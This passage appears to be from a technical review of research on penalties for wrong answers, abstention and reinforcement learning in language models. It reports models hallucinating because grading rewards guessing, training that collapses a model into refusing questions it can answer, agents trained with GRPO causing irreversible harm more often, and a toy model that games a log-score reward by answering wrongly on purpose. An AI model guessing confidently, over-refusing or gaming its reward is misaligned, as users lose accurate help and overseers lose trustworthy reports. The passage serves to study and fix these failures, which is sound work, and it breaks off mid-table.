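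In this work, "harm" means slower progress towards a higher average reward, not the harm an answer does to a person. An error that is negligible for training can therefore be the most important one for patients. The theory keeps all rewards between −1 and 1, so an answer that appears once in 10,000 times can change the average by at most 0.0002. But if an ordinary mistake has a cost of 1 and a fatal overdose has a cost of 100,000, an overdose in one answer out of 10,000 adds 10 to the expected cost per answer.

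## Charging for wrong answers and allowing models to abstain

Where a program can check an answer, developers can choose how heavily to penalize a mistake instead of inferring it from people's ratings. The error penalty, λ, is the number of points a model loses for a wrong answer. It is 0 in most tests of language models and in the usual reward for training on checkable tasks. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is a major reason models still hallucinate, or confidently state falsehoods, even after training meant to prevent it.

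### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Under right-or-wrong grading, a model that has no idea when someone's birthday is earns about 1/365 of a point on average by naming a random date and nothing by saying "I don't know." Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining never gives the highest expected score, whatever the model believes about the correct answer, because at least one possible answer must have some chance of being right. Web search or better knowledge reduces the number of uncertain questions, but some will always remain, and guessing is still the best policy for those. In a simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has only learned to predict text should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

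*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but with a penalty of one point per wrong answer, it scores −0.56 per question and GPT-5-mini scores −0.05. GPT-5-mini ranks higher at any penalty above about 0.08, so o4-mini is the better model only when a wrong answer does very little harm compared with the benefit of a right one.

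Kalai and colleagues also reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives a little, but its instructions may still rank an honest abstention below an answer rated fair despite factual errors. The review shows which behaviour the scores favour, but not how much of the hallucination in current models comes from developers optimising for those scores.

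### Stating the penalty in the question

The proposed remedy is to tell the model the penalty. Each question would come with an instruction to answer only if the model is more than t confident, along with the points for each outcome. Under Chow's rule, answering pays when the chance p of being right is above λ/(1 + λ). Setting this threshold equal to t gives the matching penalty:

λ = t/(1 − t)

The 2025 paper lists a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3, which the 2026 version uses. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds. With a penalty of 2 and a threshold of 0.75, a model following the instruction would abstain when it is 70% sure, even though answering would earn it an average of 0.7 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.1 points.

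Developers can also give 0 points for a wrong answer and t points for an abstention. Subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t converts this version into the one that penalizes wrong answers. At t = 0.75, the scores for a correct answer, an abstention and a wrong answer change from 1, 0.75 and 0 to 1, 0 and −3. Kalai and colleagues rewarded abstentions in their experiments because they find that version easier to understand.

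When a question doesn't state the penalty for a wrong answer, a model that guesses readily does best under lenient scoring and a cautious one does best under strict scoring. No model does best under both unless it is always right. If the question states the penalty, a single model could adapt and do best at every level. Kalai and colleagues accept that the stated thresholds may be somewhat arbitrary, since the real harm of an error depends on the question, the application and the users. Their tests therefore measure whether a model adapts to the stated penalty, whether or not it matches the real harm.

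The 2026 case study tested four leading models of the time on SimpleQA. It also tried a simple way of reducing hallucinations, in which the model answers twice, judges whether the answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The table shows average scores per question.

| Model | Penalty 0, unstated | Same, with agreement check | Penalty 1, unstated | Penalty 1, stated | Same, with agreement check |
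|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The agreement check lowered plain accuracy for every model, which gives a developer competing on accuracy a reason not to use it. When the question stated a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, the check raised every score. Stating the penalty without using the check also raised scores, by 0.03 to 0.20 points. When the stated penalty was 0, the researchers replaced the check with one that picks the better of the two answers, and accuracy rose by 0.01 or 0.02. Because this gain came from a different procedure, it doesn't show that the original check stops lowering accuracy once the penalty is stated.

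The models generally abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the agreement check, so they would have scored higher by never answering. A score below zero at a penalty of 3 means fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right. Kalai and colleagues call this strong overconfidence. But a model with well-calibrated confidence would get the same result if it didn't apply the threshold.

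### Whether models act on a stated penalty

In other tests, models responded much less to penalties. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek's R1, questions with penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100 for wrong answers, and asked them to maximize their expected score. The models hardly ever abstained on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, "I don't know" was one of the listed options, but no model chose it in about 70,000 answers. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is about 99% confident. The models' error rates on MedQA ranged from 6% to 36%, and even a model that is wrong 6% of the time loses an average of about 5 points per question at that penalty.

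In one GSM8K problem with a penalty of 5, DeepSeek-V3 wrote that the question was ambiguous and that "I don't know" was the safest reply, then gave a wrong answer. Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that prompts can't override what training has taught. But in their results on GPQA, a set of hard, graduate-level science questions, stating a penalty did have some effect. GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 4.9% with no stated penalty to 20.8% at a penalty of 100, and that of DeepSeek's chat model rose from 1.6% to 10.9%. Both increases were far too small for a penalty of that size.

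Models can also abstain more because of how the instruction is worded, rather than because of the stakes. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested the two separately on 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With a threshold of 0.75 in the prompt, the models abstained on 20% of questions. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 91%. Making the threshold stricter, from 0.5 to 0.9, lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the added line and by 5.5 points without it. The line also raised abstention from 4% to 54% when the prompt contained no scoring rule.

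The models already abstained on 93% of questions at a threshold of 0.5, which left little room for an increase. But four other models that abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the same line also moved by at most 3.4 points. The models may also have followed the rule but given nearly all their answers less than a 50% chance of being right. Moon can't exclude this for the prompts with the added line. Without the line, the models declined a question at one threshold and answered it at a stricter one on 13.5% of questions on average, and on 40% for one model. A model that followed the rule and had fixed confidence in each answer would not do this.

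Moon also removed the need to estimate confidence by showing each model its own answer with a stated probability that it was correct. On a measure where a model that follows the rule perfectly scores 1 and one that ignores the threshold scores 0, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did better, scoring 0.46 and 0.31. But on real questions, where they had to estimate their own confidence, their abstention with the added line rose by only about 3 points between thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9.

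Several studies that Moon summarizes did find that larger models respond to the stated penalty or threshold. Cheng-Kuang Wu and colleagues found that leading models refused more often as the penalty grew, but still didn't always make the choices that would maximize their score. The models chose better when the researchers split the task into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score. Kumaran and colleagues also found that large models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%. The same model never abstained on MedQA at a threshold of 99%. The two sets of questions differed, but this suggests that GPT-4o's willingness to answer depended on much besides the number in the prompt.

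The stronger results come mostly from newer or larger models and from harder questions. Moon's small models, like the four in the case study, scored below zero at the stricter thresholds on a version of SimpleQA, but unlike those four, they didn't abstain detectably more at 0.9 than at 0.75. GPT-5.4, which is newer than any of these, followed a stated cost ratio closely in the triage tests of Yamin and colleagues, but it had to choose between two courses of action and couldn't abstain. So some recent models can probably use a stated penalty, but a hospital can't assume that a given model does. A high abstention rate isn't enough evidence, so the hospital would have to raise the penalty, leave the rest of the prompt alone, and check that the model answers fewer questions and gets a larger share of them right.

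Developers can instead apply the threshold outside the model. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was correct, converted the reply into a calibrated probability using questions with known answers, and showed the answer only if that probability exceeded t. The share of questions answered fell from 46% at a threshold of 0.5 to 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. This clearly improved scores over the added line at 0.5, but the differences at 0.75 and 0.9 were tiny. The method depends on suitable calibration questions. When Moon calibrated on general trivia and tested on a set that includes many obscure facts, the external threshold of 0.75 let through so many wrong answers that the score was worse than if the model had never answered.

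### Training with the penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues instead apply the penalty during training, in a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. It changes only the reward in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A wrong answer earns −λ instead of 0, while a correct one still earns 1 and "I don't know" still earns 0.

The model receives a problem and permission to abstain, then writes several attempts. A program extracts the final answer from each attempt and assigns the reward, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. An answer that is in the wrong format or exceeds the length limit receives a penalty of half of λ.

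In the first experiment, the researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 80,000 logic puzzles. Each puzzle describes five to seven people who either always lie or always tell the truth, and the model has to work out who is who. With no penalty for wrong answers (λ = 0), it almost never abstained and was wrong about 15% of the time. With penalties of 1, 2 and 5, wrong answers fell to roughly 3% or less, and the models abstained far more often on hard puzzles (60% to 95%) than on easy ones (5% to 10%). At λ = 10, the model temporarily abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles, then recovered to about 10% while still declining nearly all the hard ones. At λ = 20, it stopped answering altogether. These figures are uncertain, because a caption in the paper's appendix gives wrong-answer rates of 10% to 15% for the highest penalties, while the main text gives less than 1% at λ = 10.

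The second experiment trained a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. The researchers tested each version on 2,538 problems, with 16 attempts at each.

| λ in training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.25% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.05% | 93.4% |
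| 5 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.75% | 95.8% |

The first increase in λ loses by far the fewest correct answers per error avoided. Going from λ = 0 to λ = 1 removes 5.2 percentage points of wrong answers and loses only 0.9 points of correct ones. Going from 5 to 10 removes another 2.5 points of wrong answers but loses 19 points of correct ones, which is worthwhile only if avoiding an error is worth more than about 7.6 correct answers.

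The difference between the first and last rows suggests that the model trained without a penalty would have been right on about three-quarters of the problems that the λ = 10 model declined. Declining them still makes sense at a penalty of 10, because answering is worthwhile only above 91% confidence. At that penalty, the λ = 10 model scores 0.35 per problem and the λ = 0 model scores −0.26.

The penalty used in training doesn't translate exactly into the penalty the model acts on. The model trained with λ = 1 scores slightly higher than the λ = 2 model at a penalty of 2 and the λ = 5 model at a penalty of 5. The gaps are small enough to be chance, but a developer should try several training penalties and compare the finished models at the penalty that matters. The results are probably also a little optimistic, because the researchers used the same test problems to choose which saved version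 of each model to report. About 1.6 points of the 11.4% are formatting failures, which weren't penalized in training when λ = 0. Without these, wrong answers still fell from 9.9% to 2.7%.

Mohamadi and colleagues report the same trade-off on medical exam questions, including a set that the model hadn't trained on. On MATH, their method also scored higher at every penalty above zero than a model trained to state its confidence, with a threshold applied to that confidence afterwards. This is evidence for putting costs into training, whereas the X-ray experiments generally favoured adjusting for costs afterwards. However, the two models were trained in different ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of when costs are introduced.

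### One model for many penalties

A fixed λ penalizes every wrong answer equally. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest a λ of about 100 for medical diagnosis and 1 for homework help, but errors within medicine, such as a wrong dose of a heart drug and a wrong name for a bone, differ just as much in severity. The reward formula would allow a different λ for each question, but the model would then have to determine the penalty from the question or from a number in the prompt.

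They tried the second option on MATH by picking λ at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 for each training problem and stating it in the prompt. The resulting model did abstain more as the stated penalty rose, but only by 8 percentage points over the whole range, compared with 34 points between the separately trained models. A model trained at a constant λ of 3.6, the average of the five values, did slightly better. The likely explanation is that the model largely ignored the number and learned from the average reward. Answering then pays when

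p > 3.6/(1 + 3.6) = 0.78

whichever penalty the prompt states. For a stated penalty of 0 the right threshold is 0, and for a stated penalty of 10 it is 0.91. If a company trained an assistant this way on a mixture of trivial and dangerous questions, the assistant could end up too cautious about the first and too bold about the second.

Moon ran into similar trouble with a different method, fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on examples that showed when to answer at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, a more lenient threshold that wasn't used in training. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised its answer rate at 0.75 from 1% to over 90%. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, with rates of 64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75, but the same added sentence again removed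 its caution. Training on more thresholds may help, but this result comes from a single training run.

For now, using a separate model for each penalty seems more reliable. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest arranging these models in a chain, in which each question goes first to the most cautious model and moves to the next if that model abstains. On MATH, a chain from λ = 10 down to λ = 0 answered 90.0% of problems correctly with an average of 1.6 queries per problem, close to the 91.1% from a vote among 16 attempts by the λ = 0 model. But the chain also gave wrong answers to 10.0% of problems, nearly as many as the λ = 0 model alone, because that model answers every problem the others declined. At a penalty of 10, the chain would score −0.10, compared with 0.35 for its first model alone.

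Asking the same model again has a similar drawback. On the logic puzzles, asking the λ = 1 model each question up to 64 times, until it answered, raised correct answers from 77.5% to 92.5% but also more than doubled the share of wrong ones, from about 3% to 7%. If the first abstention means that an error would be too harmful, the question should go to someone who knows more, such as a pharmacist, rather than back to the same model.

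### TruthRL's fixed threshold and TIAR's adjustment

TruthRL, a training method by Wei and colleagues, uses rewards of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. These are the same rewards as in Reinforced Hesitation with λ = 1. In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that these rewards fix the confidence threshold for answering at 0.5. A model that maximizes its expected reward will therefore give a medical answer to which it assigns a 51% probability of being right.

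Developers can raise the threshold by increasing the penalty for wrong answers or by rewarding abstentions. Under TruthRL's rewards, an answer with a chance p of being right gets an average reward of 2p − 1. If abstaining gets a reward of r, answering gives a higher average reward when 2p − 1 > r, so the threshold is (1 + r)/2. A reward of 0.8 for abstaining gives a threshold of 0.9.

Pan and colleagues object that TruthRL's fixed reward treats all questions as equally difficult. Their method, Trajectory-Informed Advantage Reweighting (TIAR), adjusts the incentive to abstain according to how well the model is doing on each question. It builds on GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples a group of answers to the same question. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and training makes answers with a positive advantage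 more likely. TIAR adds 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of every abstention, where p̂ is the share of correct answers among those that didn't abstain.

Suppose a group of eight responses contains one correct answer, three wrong ones and four abstentions. Then p̂ is 0.25, and the ordinary advantages are 1.9 for the correct answer, −1.1 for each wrong one and 0.4 for each abstention. TIAR adds 0.5 to each abstention's advantage, making it 0.9. If the developer instead raised the reward for abstaining from 0 to 0.5, the group average would rise and the correct answer's advantage would fall to 1.3, so the model would learn less from a rare correct answer. Accuracy fell by 0.76 points in a test of that simpler approach, which is why Pan and colleagues make the change after calculating the advantages.

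The adjustment strengthens the incentive on both sides of the threshold but doesn't move it. Before the adjustment, an abstention's advantage exceeds the average advantage of an answer by (1 − 2p̂)/s. Afterwards the difference is

(1 − 2p̂)(1/s + 1)

Both expressions change sign at p̂ = 0.5. A hard question already has a low p, which also weakens the objection about difficulty. Under Chow's rule, an easy and a hard question should have the same threshold if a mistake is equally harmful on both. A hospital that wants its assistant to answer only when its confidence is at least 90% would still have to change the rewards.

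The evidence that TIAR improves on TruthRL is thin. Pan and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter models on 656 questions, with one run for each setting. Their main measure combines the share of abstentions that were justified with the share of questions calling for abstention that the model declined. On one of the two models, TIAR beat TruthRL by this measure on 17 of 31 sets of questions, but coin tosses would do at least as well more than a third of the time. Pan and colleagues claim in their summary that TIAR has the best scores in five of six categories, but in their main table it comes first or joint first in two categories for one model and three for the other. The test also consists largely of questions that nobody could answer properly, such as those with a false premise, so it gives little information about how sure a model has to be before it answers a question that does have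 an answer.

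## How reinforcement learning changes the penalty that was set

A developer can choose the right error penalty, λ, and still train the wrong behaviour. A model that maximized its expected score would follow Chow's rule and answer whenever its chance of being right was above λ/(1 + λ). But reinforcement learning reaches a policy through thousands of small updates, which can produce a model that hardly ever answers, or one that acts as though the penalty were 1 when the developer set it at 4.5.

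### Policy gradients and the KL term

In policy-gradient training, the model responds to a question, a program scores the response, and an update makes that response more likely if it scored above average and less likely if it scored below. Suppose a model answers a question with probability π, abstains otherwise, and is right with probability q when it answers. An answer then scores, on average,

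m = (1 + λ)q − λ

Abstaining scores 0, so the expected score is πm. The probability π comes from a logit v, with π = σ(v), and raising v slightly changes the expected score at the rate

π(1 − π) × m

With λ = 4.5, the threshold for answering is 4.5/5.5, or 0.82. If the model gets a question right 95% of the time, m is 0.725 and the update pushes it towards answering. If it gets the question right 25% of the time, m is −3.125 and the update pushes it towards abstaining. The factor π(1 − π) scales the push. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand tries, because training then rarely samples an answer and its reward.

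Many developers also subtract a KL term, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the original model, multiplied by a strength β. If the original model answered with probability π₀, the KL term for the decision to answer is

π log(π/π₀) + (1 − π) log[(1 − π)/(1 − π₀)]

The slope of the KL penalty with respect to the logit v is π(1 − π)(v − v₀), where π is the probability that the model answers and v₀ is the original logit. The factor v − v₀ strengthens the pull back as the model moves away from v₀, but the factor π(1 − π), which also scales the reward's push, weakens it as π nears 0 or 1. For a model that originally answered 88% of the time, the pull is about 450 times weaker when it answers once in 10,000 tries than when it answers half the time, even though it has moved much further.

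### How a model learns to stop answering

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that this shared factor can leave a model stuck at almost complete abstention. The KL term, which developers usually expect to prevent such extreme changes, can add only a limited penalty. For the model that started at 88%, never answering adds log(1/0.12), or 2.1, to the KL term. With β = 0.01, that lowers the reward by 0.02 points per question, while a single wrong answer lowers it by 4.5. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) adds a special abstention token to the model's vocabulary and excludes it from the KL term because the original model never produces it, so the term doesn't limit abstention at all.

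It makes sense for the model to stop answering questions that it usually gets wrong. The damage comes from parameters that affect many questions at once. Suppose 80% of the training questions have a 25% chance of a correct answer and 20% have a 95% chance. At λ = 4.5, answering everything scores

0.8 × (−3.125) + 0.2 × 0.725 = −2.36

on average. A parameter that raises or lowers the answer rate for all questions together therefore gets a strong downward push, which also silences the questions the model knows. By the time it could learn to treat the two groups differently, it answers so rarely that it gets almost no signal from either.

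The problem is hard to see in the reward curve because the average reward rises from −2.36 towards 0 as the model stops answering, which looks like successful training. The best policy would answer only the well-known questions and earn 0.145, so the curve ends only slightly below the best possible reward. Che and colleagues show that the remaining loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t after t steps, as a developer might also expect when a healthy run levels off.

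In the class of models analysed, the collapse occurs only if all three of these conditions hold. First, the model's average accuracy on the training questions must be below the threshold, so that answering everything loses points. Second, the questions must share a bounded confidence signal and the few parameters that turn it into a decision. If each question had its own logit, every decision would settle close to Chow's rule. Third, abstaining must be an action the model takes during training, rather than a rule applied to its output later.

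The first condition isn't unusual. When the factual benchmark AA-Omniscience launched in 2025 with a penalty of 1, at least 33 of more than 36 leading models scored below zero, meaning fewer than half of the answers they gave were right. Che and colleagues infer that training these models on such questions would initially push them towards abstention, provided that they refuse when their confidence falls below a threshold. The argument doesn't cover refusals that depend on formatting or safety rules.

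In theory, a model that has nearly stopped answering can recover, though this can take a very long time. The few answers it still gives shift towards questions it tends to get right, and eventually those answers earn enough reward to push the answer rate back up. In simulations with λ = 4.5, one model started answering again after about 33,000 units of training time. Two others, one with a more accurate confidence signal and one with a less accurate signal, still hadn't after 10 million.

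Reversing the KL term, so that it measures the distance from the original model to the new one, would help keep the model from abstaining on every question. The reversed term grows without limit as the probability of answering approaches zero, and its push toward answering doesn't fade. The model would keep answering at a low rate proportional to β, although this alone wouldn't teach it which questions to answer.

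### Tests on two language models

Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on the same 80-to-20 mixture of hard and well-known trivia questions, with λ = 4.5. Each response had to begin with a token marking it as an answer or a refusal, so the researchers could directly read the probability that the model would answer. They ran the training three times.

On 500 well-known questions, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 within ten updates, and to 0.00002 or less by step 8,000. The model still knew the answers, since it was right 94% to 97% of the time when the researchers made it respond. In a control experiment, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions and kept everything else the same, including the KL term. The median stayed at 1.000 at every check, so the reward signal from the hard questions had caused the collapse on the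 well-known ones. At the end of the collapsed runs, the reward gradient was 0 and the KL gradient was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, compared with a reward gradient of 108 in the control.

A single run with a 7-billion-parameter version began from a more cautious model, which answered only 51% of the questions it could answer when it had the option to refuse. Its probability of answering also collapsed by step 10 and stayed at about 0.0001 for roughly 6,000 steps. Between steps 6,310 and 7,943, the median probability returned to 1.0, but the mean reached only 0.65, so the model still refused many questions it could have answered. In the control run, the same model was answering 93% of the time by step 10.

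These runs show that the collapse can happen in a real language model, where all the parameters are shared, which the proofs don't fully cover. They don't show how common it is. Che and colleagues chose the question mixture to meet their first condition, used short trivia questions and one family of models, and required a decision at the first token. They didn't test models that reason for a thousand tokens before saying "I don't know", which have more information when they decide.

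### How group normalization erases a penalty

A separate problem is that GRPO, the algorithm that TIAR modifies, can cancel out the size of the penalty, because it calculates advantage as the distance between a response's reward and the group's average, measured in standard deviations.

Suppose a group of eight responses contains one wrong answer and seven abstentions, with λ = 4.5. The average reward is −4.5/8, or −0.56, and the standard deviation is 1.49, so the wrong answer's advantage is (−4.5 + 0.56)/1.49, or −2.65. With λ = 99, the wrong answer's reward, the average and the standard deviation are all 22 times larger, so the advantage is still −2.65. In general, if all but one of G responses are abstentions, the one answer has an advantage of √(G − 1) if it is right and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong, whatever the penalty.

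| Group of eight | λ | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of the wrong answer | Total for answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 right, 7 abstentions | any | 2.65 | – | 2.65 |
| 1 wrong, 7 abstentions | 1 | – | −2.65 | −2.65 |
| 1 wrong, 7 abstentions | 4.5 | – | −2.65 | −2.65 |
| 3 right, 1 wrong, 4 abstentions | 1 | 1.13 | −1.89 | 1.51 |
| 3 right, 1 wrong, 4 abstentions | 4.5 | 0.70 | −2.55 | −0.44 |

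When answers are rare, a right answer and a wrong one have equal and opposite effects, as though λ were 1. Training then favours answering whenever the model is right more than 50% of the time, although the assigned penalty of 4.5 sets the threshold at 82%. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time loses an average of 0.65 points per answer under that penalty. But the average advantage of a lone answer is 0.7 × 2.65 − 0.3 × 2.65, or about 1.06, so the updates still encourage answering.

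The last two rows of the table show that the penalty still matters when answers are common. Three right answers out of four is enough to justify answering at λ = 1 but not at 4.5, and the totals have the correct signs. For questions with accuracy between 0.5 and 0.82, training therefore lowers a high answer rate and raises a very low one. Che and colleagues calculate that, with a separate logit for each question, the rate settles at a level proportional to 1/G, where G is the group size. How often the model answers these questions then depends on a number that developers usually choose to suit their computing budget.

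With normalization, larger penalties have little effect even before answers become rare. For a question that the model gets right 30% of the time, raising λ from 1 to 50 makes the ordinary policy-gradient push about 87 times stronger. The same increase only roughly doubles the normalized push in groups of 256 with an answer rate of 5%.

The researchers tested these calculations by training a four-parameter decision rule on top of a frozen language model. At low answer rates, the push was the same for every penalty they tried, up to λ = 9. The answer rate below which the penalty stopped mattering was 3.79 times lower with groups of 256 than with groups of 64, close to the predicted factor of 4.

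Some algorithms discard groups in which all the rewards are equal, such as eight abstentions, and sample new ones. This speeds up each update but doesn't change the average effect of each sampled response on the model, so it can't correct the threshold. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation restores the assigned penalty, but the 1.5-billion-parameter runs used an algorithm without that division and still collapsed.

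### Rare accidents in tasks that usually go well

Normalization can also weaken the penalty for an agent's rare accidents. In *TAP*, Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026) built SafeTask, a set of 1,295 tasks in which an agent uses software tools to carry out a harmless request. In 12.4% of episodes on average, a hidden hazard makes the direct route likely to cause irreversible damage. The agent can check first, but each check slightly reduces its reward. They trained three open models, then measured how often each caused harm when a hazard was present.

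| Training | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-3-7B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6% | 84.8% | 78.9% |
| GRPO | 99.7% | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| GRPO, penalties × 4 | 98.6% | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| GRPO, penalties × 8 | 94.3% | 94.8% | 95.9% |
| GRPO with a limit on the harm rate | 99.1% | 97.2% | 96.8% |
| TAP | 66.5% | 81.6% | 56.9% |

GRPO made every model more dangerous, and multiplying the penalties by eight still left all three worse than before training. This happens because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within each group of attempts. If seven direct attempts in a group of eight succeed with a reward of 1 and the other does serious damage, the harmful attempt's advantage is −2.65, whether its reward is −1 or −8. In a group with no hazard, seven direct attempts might earn 1 while one cautious attempt earns 0.9 because it checked first. The cautious attempt's advantage is also −2.65, so a check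 that lowered the reward by 0.1 counts as much as serious damage.

Dong and colleagues put more of the blame on the use of average reward. On their benchmarks, acting directly had a higher average reward than checking, so even a perfect optimizer would have skipped the check under the original penalties. They argue that users are risk-averse and would accept a lower average to avoid a disaster. Their method, Tail-Aware Post-training (TAP), therefore aims for a high certainty equivalent, the guaranteed reward that such a user would value as much as the uncertain one:

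(1/β) log E[e^(βr)]

Here r is the reward and β is a negative number that expresses risk aversion, unrelated to the strength of the KL term. Suppose acting directly earns 1 with 90% probability and −1 otherwise, while checking always earns 0.7. Acting directly has the higher average, 0.8, but with β = −2 its certainty equivalent is only about 0.08, so the user would prefer to check.

TAP standardizes the rewards within each group, as GRPO does. It then gives each standardized reward z a weight proportional to e^(βz), with the weights in a group adding up to 1, and sets the advantage to 1 minus the group size times the weight. With β = −2 and groups of eight, one catastrophe among seven successes has an advantage of −6.9, compared with −2.65 under GRPO. One lucky shortcut among seven cautious attempts has an advantage of 1.0 instead of 2.65. TAP thus discourages rare catastrophes more strongly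 than GRPO does and encourages rare lucky successes less.

The same formula can discourage checking early in training. If only one of eight attempts checks and there is no hazard, that attempt has the lowest reward in the group, and its advantage is also −6.9. TAP doesn't restore the assigned penalty either, because it standardizes the rewards before weighting them. This replaces the developer's cost ratio with a general aversion to the worst result in each group. The standardization seems necessary for the method to work reliably, since the harm rates without it were 71.9%, 90.8% and 99.6%.

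TAP reduced harm more clearly on a second benchmark, where Qwen3-8B learned to ask permission in almost every episode. Its harm rate there was 0%, compared with 31.2% before training and 86.3% after GRPO. On SafeTask, Qwen3-8B still did harm in two-thirds of hazardous episodes after TAP. For OLMo-3-7B on SafeTask, prompting the untrained model to be careful worked slightly better than TAP, with a harm rate of 80.0%. The models mostly kept their general abilities, but Gemma-3-4B's accuracy at recognizing when none of its tools suited a request fell from 50.8% to 37.5% on one test.

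The experiments don show how much of the failure comes from using the average and how much from normalization. A run with penalties eight times larger and no division by the spread would help separate the two, but the ablation doesn't include one. The distinction matters when setting penalties because, if a penalty already represents the full harm of an accident on a common scale, the average reward is the right target, and adding risk aversion would count part of that harm twice.

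### Training a confidence report instead

Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence, and developers apply the penalty only at deployment, by withholding answers whose reported confidence is below λ/(1 + λ). This is the reinforcement-learning counterpart of adjusting a classifier after training, which mostly did better in the X-ray experiments.

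Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had already developed such a reward, called RLCR. With y equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c for the confidence the model states, the reward is

y − (c − y)²

The second part is the Brier score. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected reward is highest, at p², when it reports c = p. The model therefore gains from honest reports and from better answers.

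Both the Brier score and the reward for correctness are necessary. Under the Brier score alone, a model with a 30% chance of being right would lose 0.21 on average if it tried its best and reported 30% confidence, but nothing if it gave a deliberately wrong answer and reported 0%. With the reward for correctness added, the model earns 0.09 on average by trying its best and 0 by answering wrongly on purpose.

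Replacing the Brier score with the log score brings the problem back, even though both are proper scoring rules. An honest attempt with a 30% chance of being right would average 0.3 − 0.61 = −0.31, so the deliberate error scores better again. Damani and colleagues saw this happen in a toy prediction task. The model trained with the log score almost always gave an invalid answer with 0% confidence, which made it perfectly calibrated and never right. The model trained with the Brier score was right 34.4% of the time. The log score gives more weight to rare events, which helps a classifier that can't choose what happens to the patient, but a language model chooses the answer whose correctness it then predicts.

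Che and colleagues recommend giving correctness more weight than the Brier score. With equal weights, raising the chance of a right answer from 0 to 1% increases the expected reward by only 0.0001. Doubling the weight on correctness raises that increase to 0.0101, so the model is rewarded more for improving on questions it initially has almost no chance of answering correctly.

Because the model answers every time, every sample shows whether its confidence was justified. For a fixed question, the slope of the expected score with respect to c is 2(p − c), where c is the confidence the model reports and p is its real chance of being right. A model that reports 95% when its real chance is 25% therefore gets a strong correction, no matter how few of its answers would pass the threshold at deployment. In a simulation where the best policy at λ = 4.5 would answer 46.9% of questions, the model trained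 on confidence reports answered 44.2% and the model trained with the penalty answered none.

The same approach worked on the trivia questions. For the smaller language model, the share of well-known questions passing the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The larger model, run only once, reached 98% and 94%. A small added component estimated confidence from the model's internal state, so these results don't show that confidence stated in words would work as well. Che and colleagues cite work by Kumaran and others suggesting that stated confidence reflects how committed a model is to its answer more than whether the answer is right.

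RLCR uses stated confidence. Damani and colleagues report that it substantially improved calibration without reducing accuracy, on both familiar and new kinds of question, while ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse. RLCR also outperformed separate classifiers trained to estimate confidence afterwards.

### Where training with the penalty did better

Good average calibration doesn't guarantee good decisions at a strict threshold. In their MATH comparison, Mohamadi and colleagues used RLCR to train the confidence-reporting model from the same base model as the penalty-trained models. They applied the threshold λ/(1 + λ) to the RLCR model's stated confidence, and used a separate penalty-trained model for each λ. The last column gives the difference in points per 100 problems.

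| λ | Correct: RLCR | Correct: penalty | Wrong: RLCR | Wrong: penalty | Abstained: RLCR | Abstained: penalty | Lead of penalty training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.7% | 88.5% | 11.3% | 11.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% | −0.3 |
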